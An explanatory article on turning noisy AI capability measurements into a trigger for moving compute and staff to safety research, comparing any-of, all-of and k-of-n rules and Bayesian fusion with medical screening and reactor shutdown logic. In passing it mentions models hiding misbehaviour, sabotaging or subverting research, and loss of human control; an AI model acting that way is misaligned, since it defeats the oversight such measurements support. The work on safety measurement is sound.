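# Combining noisy AI capability indicators into one signal for shifting research toward safety

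## The decision the signal serves and the measurements that feed it

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, divide their researchers and computing power ("compute") between capability research, which makes models stronger, and safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm. A safety-shift signal is an output, built from one or more measurements, that such a company uses to decide when to move people and compute from capability work to safety work. The signal may be a yes or no, or a graded number used to raise the safety share (the fraction of AI research labor or research compute that goes to safety) step by step.

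The company wants to shift research toward safety before its models become dangerous, but nobody can directly observe when that will be. The company can instead score a model on standard tests, run experiments on what people achieve with its help, and estimate how much it speeds up research. All of these indicators have errors, sometimes in the same direction at the same time, so it matters how the company combines them.

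### What a late shift costs, and an early one

If the shift comes late, dangerous capabilities arrive before the methods for controlling them. Automating research may widen this gap. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI may speed up safety research less than capability research because safety is harder to measure: researchers struggle to tell whether a safety method works when a model hides its misbehavior.

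If the company shifts too early, it gives up progress and loses customers, perhaps to a less careful rival. In August 2026, IFP, a Washington think tank, examined calls to slow automated AI research and listed economic growth and new cures among the things slower progress could delay. A needless shift also makes the signal less credible, because staff who were pulled off their projects by a false alarm will doubt the next alarm, which may be correct.

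These two losses determine how much evidence a developer should ask for. Let *L* be the loss from failing to shift when the danger is there, *E* the loss from shifting when it is not, and *p* the probability that the danger is there. Shifting is the better choice when *pL* exceeds (1 − *p*)*E*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *E*/(*E* + *L*). If *L* is nine times *E*, for example, the developer should shift once *p* exceeds 10 percent. However, nobody knows *L* or *E* at all well.

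Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a paper of October that its author revised in November, offers an economic model of what is at stake. A laboratory splits its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. At "full speed" the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. The story begins when AI fully automates coding and ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. Installed compute doubles every six months, and stronger models do research faster. The catastrophe in question is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and its chance per month is

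$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

*F* is capability, *h* is the danger each month of having a model of that capability in use, and *k* is the danger of each further step up in capability, however fast the laboratory takes it. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which scales down every later danger, so adding ln 2 to *S* halves them. Summing λ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed, that probability is 75 percent, which corresponds to *H* = ln 4.

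Extra compute for safety must come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service but doesn't delay any capability. Taking it from capability research delays every capability; a laboratory that halves its research share finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay gives safety knowledge longer to accumulate before each new level, but it also prolongs exposure at each level and makes customers wait longer for the finished product. Gan finds that customers are the better source if they could use more than about 63.5 percent of all compute once the race is over, and that below this figure some should come from capability research too. The result also depends on the starting shares. When capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute, slowing it is the better choice however much customers could use. Anthropic's financial statements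 imply that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, though that figure includes free users and some safety work.

With a cap on lost services worth about 2.1 months of average customer use, and customers paying, the model gives these results:

| Rule | Safety share of all compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
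| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| One switch | 25.8% for about the first year, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve steps | Over a third at the start, falling to 5% by the halfway mark in capability | 51.0% |

The headline fall from 75 to 51 percent therefore depends on the timing of the compute as well as the amount. Knowledge a laboratory gains at the start protects against everything that follows, and customers lose less when compute is taken from them early, because there is less of it and the models are weaker.

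Gan does not report a case in which the shift comes late, but one can be calculated from the published equations. If the laboratory adopts the constant 14.8 percent share six months into the period instead of at its start, the probability of catastrophe is about 64 percent rather than 58. A twelve-month delay raises it to about 71 percent and removes most of the benefit. Later starts also burden customers less, so these comparisons do not hold that burden equal. Capability reaches its halfway mark only around month 15, and three quarters of the danger comes after that, so a developer that waited until the danger was plain would have about three months left.

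These percentages all follow from assumptions, and none is a forecast. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from August 2026, which gives the number "for the sake of example". Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the outset would cut the risk from 75 percent to 40, a figure from the same example. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), acknowledges that nobody has measured this productivity in units of hazard. If the risk starts at 25 percent instead of 75, the best rule lowers it to 14. The results also depend heavily on productivity. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, and the underlying dangers stay the same, the risk at full speed is 97.9 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it only to 96.8.

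The baseline also assumes that safety knowledge never goes stale as AI models change, which makes an early shift look better than it would otherwise. The model's regulator observes capability exactly, so compute shares can change at a known milestone, but real developers can't observe *F* this way. The model also covers only compute, while shifting research labor requires people to change fields, which is presumably slower than reassigning chips. Despite these limits, the model supports a mostly qualitative conclusion that months of delay do substantial harm if safety knowledge builds up over time and danger is concentrated toward the end.

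The AI Futures Project would have government set the shares. Its example minimums are 70 percent of compute for serving outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability work. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the proposal would have companies publish the results of their safety compute, and by default the code, so that competitors also get any capability gain. The safety minimum would start low, at perhaps 5 percent, and rise once the arrangement seemed to work. Gan cites three figures for comparison. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. The denominators differ, so the figures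 give only a rough sense of the range.

The AI Futures Project wants government to adjust the minimums according to a capability metric such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many benchmarks on one scale. It expects that companies might try to game whatever metric government picks. IFP has a similar scheme, which would specify which automated research activities are dangerous, set a threshold, and give companies reason to move compute and talent elsewhere once they exceed it. Both schemes depend on the accuracy of the measurements that trigger them.

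### Three families of indicator

Chan and colleagues list fourteen candidate metrics for the automation of AI research. Five are experimental: test scores, comparisons between people and AI, drills in which a model tries to sabotage research, tests for misaligned behavior, and gains in compute efficiency. Two rely on staff surveys. Three come from daily operations, such as how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems try to subvert the work. Four come from the organization's records: headcount, the distribution of compute, the ratio of compute to total research spending, and lists of what AI systems may do without approval. They argue that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and that the metrics are most useful together. Some would be badly misleading on their own. Headcount, for example, should fall as AI replaces researchers, but human labor may become more valuable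 just before full automation, so a company that waited for headcount to fall before acting could act too late.

Most of the evidence developers now cite for growing capability falls into three of these families: benchmarks, uplift studies and measures of research speed-up.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it measures a model working alone under test conditions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, scores models by the length of task they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), that length rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Results come quickly because a developer can run the test as soon as a model exists. But test questions that leak into training data inflate scores, and a poor test set-up lowers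 them. Real research also has vaguer goals and messier feedback than any benchmark. Models can become too capable for a benchmark to measure. METR could place Claude Mythos Preview only at "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what its tasks can measure. A threshold above that range would be useless until METR wrote harder tasks.

An uplift study compares people's performance with and without AI help, so it measures more directly what a model changes in practice. Chan and colleagues recommend giving the same research tasks to three groups: people alone, AI alone, and people using AI under a fixed protocol. In April 2026, Anthropic ran a study with roughly the first two groups, on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the floor and the ceiling of performance in about a week, while a team of AI agents closed 97 percent in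 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. This is suggestive, but the human sample was small, the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and without a group of people using AI, the study can't estimate how much AI helps a person. Full studies are slow because they need skilled participants and a lot of organizing. Anthropic estimates that the length of task models can handle doubles about every four months, so a trial that takes four months to run and write up would describe a model one doubling behind the frontier.

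Measures of research speed-up observe the research process itself, and it is essential to say what has become faster. On one task, rewriting code so that it trains a small model more quickly, Claude went from a threefold speed-up in May 2025 to a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. That measures the code Claude wrote, not the pace of Anthropic's research. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic staff, the median estimate of individual output was about four times what it would have been without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. The overall rate of progress has risen less. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, while users of Anthropic's strongest internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times normal. A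 poll takes days, but a change in the rate of progress shows only after several models have come out, and METR's investigation took 11 weeks. Poll answers are subjective, however, and can drift, since staff may overrate AI's help while it is new and underrate it once they are used to it.

The families can disagree, and so can two readings within one family. IFP noted in August 2026 that Anthropic's own benchmarking showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

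### Hits, false alarms and three kinds of error

The danger level is the true capability level at which the shift should happen. A threshold is the reading at which a developer agrees to treat an indicator as having fired. The developer chooses the threshold but can only guess where the danger level lies. Sensitivity is the probability that an indicator, or a rule for combining several, fires when a model has reached the danger level. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it fires when no model has reached it. Raising a threshold lowers both, so a developer who wants fewer false alarms from the same indicator has to accept missing more models that have reached the danger level.

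More indicators can ease that trade-off, but how much depends on the kind of error in them. Random noise, such as a lucky run or an unusually able group of participants, differs from one indicator to the next. Shared error, also called common-cause error, moves several readings together. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude succeeds at 76 percent of its most open-ended coding tasks and that Anthropic's best model beats a researcher's choice of next step 64 percent of the time. A Claude model judges both results, so if it overrates Claude's work, both figures are too high. Constant bias pushes readings the same way every time, as when testers consistently fail to elicit a model's best performance (the elicitation gap).

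A made-up example shows how differently these behave. The danger level is 100, the threshold is 90, and each indicator's reading varies around the true level with a standard deviation of 10 points. The simplest combination averages four indicators. The false-alarm column is for a model whose true level is 80.

| Source of error | Sensitivity: one indicator → average of four | False-alarm rate: one indicator → average of four |
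|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 84% → 98% | 16% → 2% |
| Same spread, mostly shared | 84% → 88% | 16% → 12% |
| Independent noise, and every reading 20 points too low | 16% → 2% | about 0% → about 0% |

In the middle row, the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of 8 points and the private part has a standard deviation of 6. Averaging *n* indicators leaves a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²/*n*), which never falls below 8 however many indicators a developer adds. In the bottom row, averaging makes the combined reading steadier around the wrong value, so the developer is more likely to miss the danger with four indicators than with one.

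A developer who knows the size of a constant bias can lower the threshold to match. If the bias isn't corrected, it delays the signal. Suppose the length of task a model can handle doubles every four months, and a test measures only half of that length. The measured length will then cross the threshold four months late, or seven months late with the seven-month doubling time that IFP cites.

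## Theory: any-of, all-of and k-of-n rules

The averaging example put all four readings on one scale, but real indicators rarely share one. A benchmark index is measured in points, an uplift study measures the gap between groups of people, and a speed-up measure is a multiple of the normal pace. A developer can avoid this problem by setting a threshold for each indicator and counting how many readings cross their thresholds. A k-of-n rule fires the safety-shift signal when at least *k* of the *n* indicators cross. An any-of rule is the special case where *k* = 1, and an all-of rule is the case where *k* = *n*.

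Other fields have used these rules for decades. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) surveys how sensor networks reach joint decisions and calls all three "counting rules". Doctors who use several tests for one disease call any-of "believe the positive" and all-of "believe the negative".

### Error rates when the indicators err independently

Suppose the indicators err independently once the true state is fixed. If a model has reached the danger level, for example, the fact that one indicator missed it says nothing about whether another will. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that indicator *i* fires. An all-of rule fires only if every indicator does, so the probabilities multiply. An any-of rule stays silent only if every indicator does, so the probabilities of silence multiply:

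$$P_{\text{all}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad P_{\text{any}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Each formula does two jobs. With the indicators' sensitivities put in, it gives the sensitivity of the rule, and with their false-alarm rates put in, it gives the rule's false-alarm rate. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive the same formulas for medical tests. For a k-of-n rule whose indicators all fire with the same probability *p*, the formula adds up the chances of exactly *k* crossings, exactly *k* + 1, and so on up to *n*:

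$$P_{k\text{-of-}n} = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

When the probabilities differ, one has to calculate the probability of each combination separately and add the results. For two-of-three, the sum simplifies to *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃.

The following example uses three indicators of the same danger level: a benchmark index (B), an uplift study (U) and a speed-up measure (S). Their error rates are invented for illustration.

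| | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| B, benchmark index | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| U, uplift study | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| S, speed-up measure | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Any-of rule | 0.976 | 0.273 |
| Two-of-three rule | 0.788 | 0.026 |
| All-of rule | 0.336 | 0.00075 |

The two-of-three sensitivity is 0.788, the sum of the chances that only B and U fire (0.80 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.144), only B and S fire (0.224), only U and S fire (0.084), and all three fire (0.336).

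The any-of rule misses about one dangerous model in 40, but it raises a false alarm in more than a quarter of rounds where nothing is wrong. The all-of rule almost never raises a false alarm, but it misses two dangerous models out of three, more than its weakest indicator misses alone. Böttcher and colleagues show that an all-of rule is never more sensitive than its least sensitive test, while an any-of rule is always at least as sensitive as its most sensitive test. The two-of-three rule looks attractive here because it is nearly as sensitive as B alone, with about a quarter of B's false alarms.

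These figures depend heavily on the independence assumption, but some limits hold without it. For two tests, *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives the sum of the two false-alarm rates as the upper limit on the any-of rule's false-alarm rate, and the sum of the two sensitivities minus one as the lower limit on the all-of rule's sensitivity. The same reasoning extends to three tests. No matter how the errors of B, U and S depend on one another, the any-of rule's false-alarm rate lies between 0.15 and 0.30, and the all-of rule's sensitivity lies between 0.10 and 0.60. Where the true figures fall in those ranges depends on the errors that the indicators share.

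Counting also gives every indicator equal weight. Abdelkader and colleagues point out that this makes the best use of yes/no reports only when the reports are independent and equally reliable. In other cases, counting is appealing because it is simple. They add that converting a reading into a yes or no discards information, since a reading far above its threshold counts the same as one just above it.

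Under two-of-three, a developer can run B and S first and run U, the slow uplift study, only if they disagree. With the rates above, that happens in 22 percent of rounds when the model is below the danger level and in 38 percent when it is at or above it. The rule's error rates stay the same, but when B and S disagree, the developer has to wait for an uplift study that hasn't started. Böttcher and colleagues recommend running slow medical tests in parallel to avoid this delay. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes a related scheme, "believe the extreme", in which only people with an indeterminate first result take the second test. Here that would mean running an uplift study only when the benchmark result is near its threshold.

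### Why the rule and the thresholds belong together

In the table, any-of is the most cautious rule and all-of the least, but only if the individual thresholds stay fixed. A developer that finds the any-of rule triggers too easily can keep the rule and make every threshold harder to meet, and one that finds the all-of rule triggers too slowly can make every threshold easier to meet.

The sensitivity lost this way depends on how an indicator's readings are distributed. If they follow a bell curve with the same spread for safe and dangerous models, the rates already given imply that the two means are 2.12 standard deviations apart for B, 1.90 for U and 1.56 for S. One can then adjust the thresholds until all three rules have the same false-alarm rate and compare their sensitivity. Where the table below uses adjusted thresholds, each indicator has the same individual false-alarm rate.

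| False-alarm rate of the whole rule | Any-of sensitivity | Two-of-three sensitivity | All-of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | 0.675 | 0.788 | 0.731 |
| 0.273 | 0.976 | 0.984 | 0.957 |

To bring the any-of rule down to a false-alarm rate of 0.026, the developer has to hold each indicator to 0.0087 per round. B then catches only 40 percent of dangerous models, U 32 percent and S 21 percent, and the rule catches 67.5 percent. To bring the all-of rule up to the same rate, the developer lets each indicator raise a false alarm almost 30 percent of the time, and the rule catches 73 percent. At that rate, all-of therefore catches more dangerous models than any-of, which is supposedly the more cautious rule. Two-of-three catches the most in both rows, but a different shape of curve or a less even set of indicators could change the order.

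When a developer promises to act "if any indicator suggests danger", readers therefore learn little about how cautious it is until it also gives the thresholds. Abdelkader and colleagues note that fitting even a simple count to a chosen false-alarm rate requires statistical information or validation data. An AI developer can estimate false-alarm rates by running its indicators on older models that turned out to be harmless. But it has no comparable collection of models known to have passed the danger level, so its estimates of sensitivity will rest mostly on judgment. Which false-alarm rate to aim for depends on how much harm false alarms and missed dangers would each do.

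### How false alarms accumulate

All the rates so far describe one round of testing on one model. A developer tests many models, some of them several times, so the chance of at least one false alarm across all those rounds is what matters in practice.

White and Algeri (2023), in *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, worked this out for medical screening. If test *d* has false-alarm rate *p*_d and a healthy person takes it *T*_d times, the chance of at least one false positive is

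$$P = 1 - \prod_{d}(1-p_d)^{T_d}$$

One analysis took error rates from 116 studies of screening for five cancers and six sexually transmitted diseases, and applied US guidelines on who should be screened and how often. A mammogram gives a false positive 4.9 percent of the time and a Pap test 5.0 percent. But a woman in the baseline group, who does not smoke and has no pregnancies, has an 85.5 percent chance of at least one false positive in her lifetime. For baseline men, who take far fewer tests, the chance is 38.9 percent.

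An any-of rule over many AI indicators works the same way. If a developer gave each of Chan and colleagues' fourteen candidate metrics a threshold with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and acted whenever any metric crossed its threshold, the chance of a false alarm would be 51 percent in one round and 94 percent over four. The next table gives these chances for B, U and S, along with how long each rule takes to fire once a model has reached the danger level.

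| Rule | False alarm in 1 round | At least one in 4 rounds | At least one in 12 rounds | Average rounds until it fires, once the danger is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-of | 27% | 72% | 98% | 1.02 |
| Two-of-three | 2.6% | 10% | 27% | 1.27 |
| All-of | 0.08% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.98 |

With a round every quarter, the any-of rule would very probably give a false alarm within three years. The all-of rule would fire almost six months later, on average, than a rule that fired in the first round after the danger arrived. In the calculation from Gan's model, a delay of that length removed over a third of the benefit of shifting. The two-of-three rule would fire less than a month later, on average, than the same first-round rule.

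These figures assume that rounds are independent. Rising capability would shorten the delays, since a stronger model is easier to detect. A flaw that persists in a test across rounds would do more harm, because an all-of rule never fires if one of its indicators can never detect the capability.

The false-positive rate in the first round can also be a poor guide to later rounds. *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms* followed women through ten mammography visits. The false-positive rate was 4.1 percent at the first visit, 2.2 percent at the second, and between 1.4 and 1.9 percent from the third to the ninth. Applying the first visit's rate to all ten would predict a cumulative risk of 34 percent, but the study found 18.2 percent. A developer should probably expect a similar pattern while it is learning how a new test behaves.

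How often a company tests matters as much as where it sets the threshold. *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* models a bowel-cancer test with a 2 percent false-positive rate, taken every other year from age 50. By age 74, about 18 percent of healthy people would have had a false positive. Testing every year raises that to about 30 percent, while keeping the two-year interval but using a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate raises it to about 40 percent. Similarly, a company that moves from quarterly to monthly testing without changing its thresholds becomes more likely to get a false alarm over the same period.

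The obvious remedy is to tighten each threshold as the number of checks grows. Fourteen indicators checked four times a year make 56 checks. To keep the yearly chance of a false alarm at 10 percent, each check could have a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.19 percent. On the bell-curve assumption, an indicator as good as B would then catch a dangerous model only 22 percent of the time. If all fourteen were independent measures of the same danger, each as good as B, the any-of rule would still catch it 97 percent of the time. If only one of them covered the danger that arose, the rule would catch it close to 22 percent of the time.

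### Several measures of one capability, or several routes to harm

That gap comes from two situations that are easy to confuse. In one, a developer has several measurements of a single capability. These ought to agree, and when they don't, at least one is wrong. The counting rule handles this measurement error, and it makes sense to discount a lone high reading. In the other, the developer watches several separate ways in which a model could become dangerous, and the readings need not agree. A model that can do serious harm by one route is dangerous even if it is very weak on all the others. Böttcher and colleagues give a medical example in which influenza A and influenza B are both circulating. A patient has influenza if either strain-specific test is correctly positive, so the diagnosis doesn't require both.

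Applying the wrong rule causes serious errors. Suppose a model becomes dangerous by only one of three routes to harm. Each route has three indicators, and every indicator has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10.

| How the nine indicators are combined | Catches the dangerous model | False alarm when all routes are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Any-of over all nine | 99.6% | 61% |
| Two-of-three within each route, any-of across routes | 90% | 8% |
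| Two-of-three within each route, two-of-three across routes | 5% | 0.2% |

Requiring several indicators of the same route to agree removes most false alarms and reduces sensitivity only modestly. If the rule instead requires different routes to agree, it will almost certainly miss a danger that arises through one route, because the signal then fires only if there is also a second danger or a false alarm on another route.

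In many threats, a single route may require several capabilities at once. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), a company that tests AI models for security risks, sets out a method for such cases. The first step turns test results into a level for each capability. Testers sort their tasks by difficulty, run each one several times, and plot the success rate at each difficulty. The curve usually falls from near 100 percent to near zero over a middle range of difficulties. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate the testers chose in advance, such as 10 percent.

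The choice of that rate greatly affects the measured level. For example, a model might succeed at 98 percent of tasks of difficulty 1, 80 percent at difficulty 2, 35 percent at 3, 12 percent at 4 and 4 percent at 5. Its level is about 4.3 with a cut-off of 10 percent and about 2.7 with a cut-off of 50 percent. A low cut-off suits threats in which an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. Irregular acknowledges that a single number loses some of the information in the curve, but defends using one because decisions often require it.

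The second step compares the levels with the threat. Irregular observes that a threat can usually come about through several combinations of capabilities, and that each combination has its own set of minimum requirements. A model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements in any one set. In logical notation, where *c*ᵢ is the model's level in capability *i* and *r*ᵢⱼ is the minimum for that capability in set *R*ⱼ:

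$$\text{risk} = \bigvee_{j}\;\bigwedge_{i \in R_j}\,(c_i \ge r_{ij})$$

This is an any-of rule across the sets and an all-of rule within each. Irregular's example is an autonomous AI agent that attacks large corporate networks. A model that can only spear-phish (trick particular people with tailored messages) is irrelevant to that threat. Once it also has basic knowledge of how to exploit software flaws and move between machines inside a network ("lateral movement"), the risk changes dramatically.

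An average can't show whether a model meets a requirement set. Suppose a set requires phishing at level 3, lateral movement at level 2 and exploitation at level 2. A model with levels 5, 1 and 1 does not meet it and a model with levels 3, 2 and 2 does, but both have the same average. Averaging results within a test suite has the same problem. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Pattern Labs staff, argues that whether success at 5 percent of the tasks is dangerous depends entirely on the threat.

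Irregular's rule takes the measured levels as given, so errors in those levels still need to be handled. If a route needs three capabilities and testers recognize each one 80 percent of the time when it is present, they will recognize all three only 51 percent of the time. With three measures of each capability and a two-of-three vote on each, the chance of recognizing all three rises to 72 percent. Gekker and colleagues recommend overlap between tests for a similar reason, because a capable model may fail one test and a weak one may pass another more or less by luck. They also want experts to agree on thresholds while designing the evaluation, since disagreements about what counts as dangerous are much harder to settle once the results are in.

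The hard part is writing the requirement sets, which Irregular leaves to separate threat modeling. If a set is missing, nobody watches the route it would have described, whichever voting rule is used.

### Voting in a reactor protection system

Nuclear power plants have used k-of-n rules for decades to decide when to shut down a reactor. A missed shutdown can damage the core, while an unnecessary one costs money and stresses the plant.

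The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission training manual, describes a typical reactor shutdown system. Four separate channels measure the pressure in the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. When one channel reads more than 2,385 pounds per square inch, an electronic switch in that channel turns off, and a contact opens in each of two logic cabinets. Power still flows around the open contact, so the reactor keeps running. If any second channel also reads too high, the circuit breaks, the trip breakers open, and the control rods lose power and fall into the core. Each channel has its own sensor, wiring and power supply, so no single failure can block a necessary shutdown. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, having several sensors is also meant to prevent one faulty sensor from shutting down a healthy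 plant.

The arithmetic explains the choice of two-of-four. Suppose each channel misses 1 percent of emergencies and responds 1 percent of the time when there is no emergency. A one-of-four rule would shut the reactor down needlessly in 3.9 percent of cases, and a four-of-four rule would miss 3.9 percent of real emergencies. A two-of-four rule would shut it down needlessly in 0.06 percent of cases and miss about four emergencies in a million, so it keeps both errors rare, especially missed emergencies.

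The number of sensors that must agree varies by signal. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) lists sixteen trip signals for a representative Westinghouse plant. Most use two-of-four logic and a few use two-of-three. The two that guard against a power surge at startup need only one sensor out of two, presumably because an unneeded shutdown does little harm when the reactor is producing hardly any power. One of the two triggers for the turbine signal requires all four of the turbine's stop valves to be shut.

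Across different conditions, the rule is any-of. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, for a planned plant in Texas, has the system shut the reactor down when "any one or more" of the listed conditions occur. Another reactor design document, on file with the NRC, uses the same two layers for its emergency safeguards. Low pressurizer pressure, low steam-line pressure, low coolant temperature or high containment pressure will each trigger them, and two of four divisions must agree on each reading. A fifth trigger is manual, so an operator can act on trouble that the sensors miss. This arrangement did best in the nine-indicator example, with votes to deal with error in each measurement and any-of across the separate dangers.

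Reactor engineers also had to decide how to handle missing readings. When technicians take a channel out of service to test its switch, they put it in the tripped position, so the logic counts it as a vote to shut down. During the test, one more vote from the remaining three channels is enough to shut down the reactor. If the system loses power, it likewise goes into a safe state or one that the designers have shown to be acceptable.

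An AI developer will face this problem often, since uplift studies finish late. Abdelkader and colleagues say that the threshold for the count has to change when reports are missing. If U is not ready and the developer still requires two crossings, its two-of-three rule becomes an all-of rule on B and S, with a sensitivity of 0.56 and a false-alarm rate of 0.015. If it counts the missing study as a crossing, as is done in a reactor, either B or S is enough, and the sensitivity rises to 0.94 and the false-alarm rate to 0.235. Both choices are defensible, but a developer that has not chosen beforehand will probably end up with the first, and its signal will become less sensitive whenever a study is late.

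The comparison with reactors has limits. Technicians can send a reactor channel an artificial signal to see whether it trips, but nobody can check an AI test suite against a model known to be dangerous. Voting also doesn't eliminate false alarms in reactors. According to Idaho National Laboratory, trips of the protection system itself were the second-largest source of shutdowns, after problems with feedwater. Eide and colleagues attribute about 95 percent of the estimated chance that the Westinghouse system fails on demand to common-cause failures, even though its designers had taken great care to keep the channels separate.

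## Theory: weighted indices and Bayesian fusion

Counting rules leave out two things a developer usually has some view on: how likely the danger was before the tests, and how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Bayesian fusion combines that initial likelihood with the readings to calculate the probability that a model has reached the danger level. The harm from each kind of mistake then determines how high that probability must be before the developer shifts research toward safety.

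### From readings to a probability

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 20 percent chance means odds of 0.25, or one to four. The developer starts with prior odds that the model has reached the danger level (*D*) and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the test result *r*, which is how much more probable that result is if the danger is there than if it is not:

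$$\frac{P(D\mid r)}{1-P(D\mid r)} = \frac{P(D)}{1-P(D)}\times\frac{P(r\mid D)}{P(r\mid \text{not } D)}$$

If the indicators' errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. The ratio is sensitivity / false-alarm rate for an indicator that crosses its threshold, and (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate) for one that does not. With the error rates given earlier for the benchmark index (B), the uplift study (U) and the speed-up measure (S), the odds are multiplied by 0.80/0.10 = 8 if B crosses its threshold and by 0.20/0.90 = 0.22 if it does not. The corresponding figures are 12 and 0.42 for U, and 4.7 and 0.35 for S.

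Suppose the prior probability is 20 percent and only B fires. The odds become 0.25 × 8 × 0.42 × 0.35 = 0.297, which is a probability of 0.297/1.297, or about 23 percent. The same calculation gives the other results:

| Indicators that fire | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| S alone | 0.44 | 0.098 |
| U alone | 0.94 | 0.190 |
| B alone | 1.19 | 0.229 |
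| U and S | 12.4 | 0.757 |
| B and S | 15.7 | 0.797 |
| B and U | 33.9 | 0.894 |
| All three | 448 | 0.991 |

When only U crosses its threshold, the probability falls slightly, from 20 percent to 19, because the lack of crossings in B and S outweighs a positive uplift study. The large increase comes when a second indicator also crosses its threshold.

A negative result is reassuring only if the indicator would probably have fired on a dangerous model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for safety tests in which a model produces no harmful output. AdvBench, for example, has 520 prompts that ask for harmful content. If an unsafe model would misbehave on 1 percent of them and an acceptable model half as often, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07 and would lower a 20 percent prior that the model is unsafe to under 2 percent. If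 the unsafe model would misbehave on only 0.1 percent, and the acceptable one again half as often, the ratio is 0.77 and the 20 percent falls only to 16. Kaur applies the same reasoning to red teaming, in which testers actively try to provoke harmful output. An attack method that works 90 percent of the time on safe and unsafe models alike provides no evidence when it fails. Similarly, if a capability benchmark is so hard that most dangerous models would fail it too, a failing score should barely change a developer's estimate of the risk.

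### How costs and priors choose the counting rule

The developer should shift once the probability of danger, given the test results, exceeds *E*/(*E* + *L*), where, as before, *E* is the loss from a needless shift and *L* is the loss from a missed danger. Expressed as odds, the threshold is *E*/*L*.

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the posterior probability exceeds 1/11, or 0.091. A crossing by S alone, the weakest indicator, gives 0.098, so the Bayesian rule is any-of. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.25. Every pair of crossings reaches it but no single crossing does, so the rule is two-of-three. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.909. The strongest pair, B and U, gives only 0.894, so the developer needs all three crossings.

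The three counting rules therefore come out of one calculation with different costs. The full range of costs looks like this, still with a prior of 20 percent:

| Cost of a miss, as a multiple of a false alarm | When to shift |
|---|---|
| Above 121 | Always |
| 9.2 to 121 | Any indicator fires |
| 4.3 to 9.2 | B or U fires |
| 3.4 to 4.3 | B fires, or U and S both fire |
| 0.32 to 3.4 | Any two fire |
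| 0.25 to 0.32 | B and at least one other fire |
| 0.12 to 0.25 | B and U both fire |
| 0.009 to 0.12 | All three fire |
| Below 0.009 | Never |

In the top and bottom rows, no test result would change the decision, so the developer gains nothing by testing. In some of the narrower bands, a rule other than counting works best. For example, when a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should ignore S. Even then, the average loss under the best counting rule (two-of-three) is only about 19 percent higher than under the best possible rule.

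Choosing the wrong count can lead to much larger losses. When a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the any-of rule loses an average of 0.27 *E* per round, two-of-three loses 0.44 *E* and all-of loses 1.33 *E*. When a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the average losses are 2.19 *L* for any-of, 0.25 *L* for two-of-three and 0.14 *L* for all-of. Two-of-three is second best in both cases and avoids the largest losses, which is a reasonable argument for it when a developer has little idea how bad each error would be.

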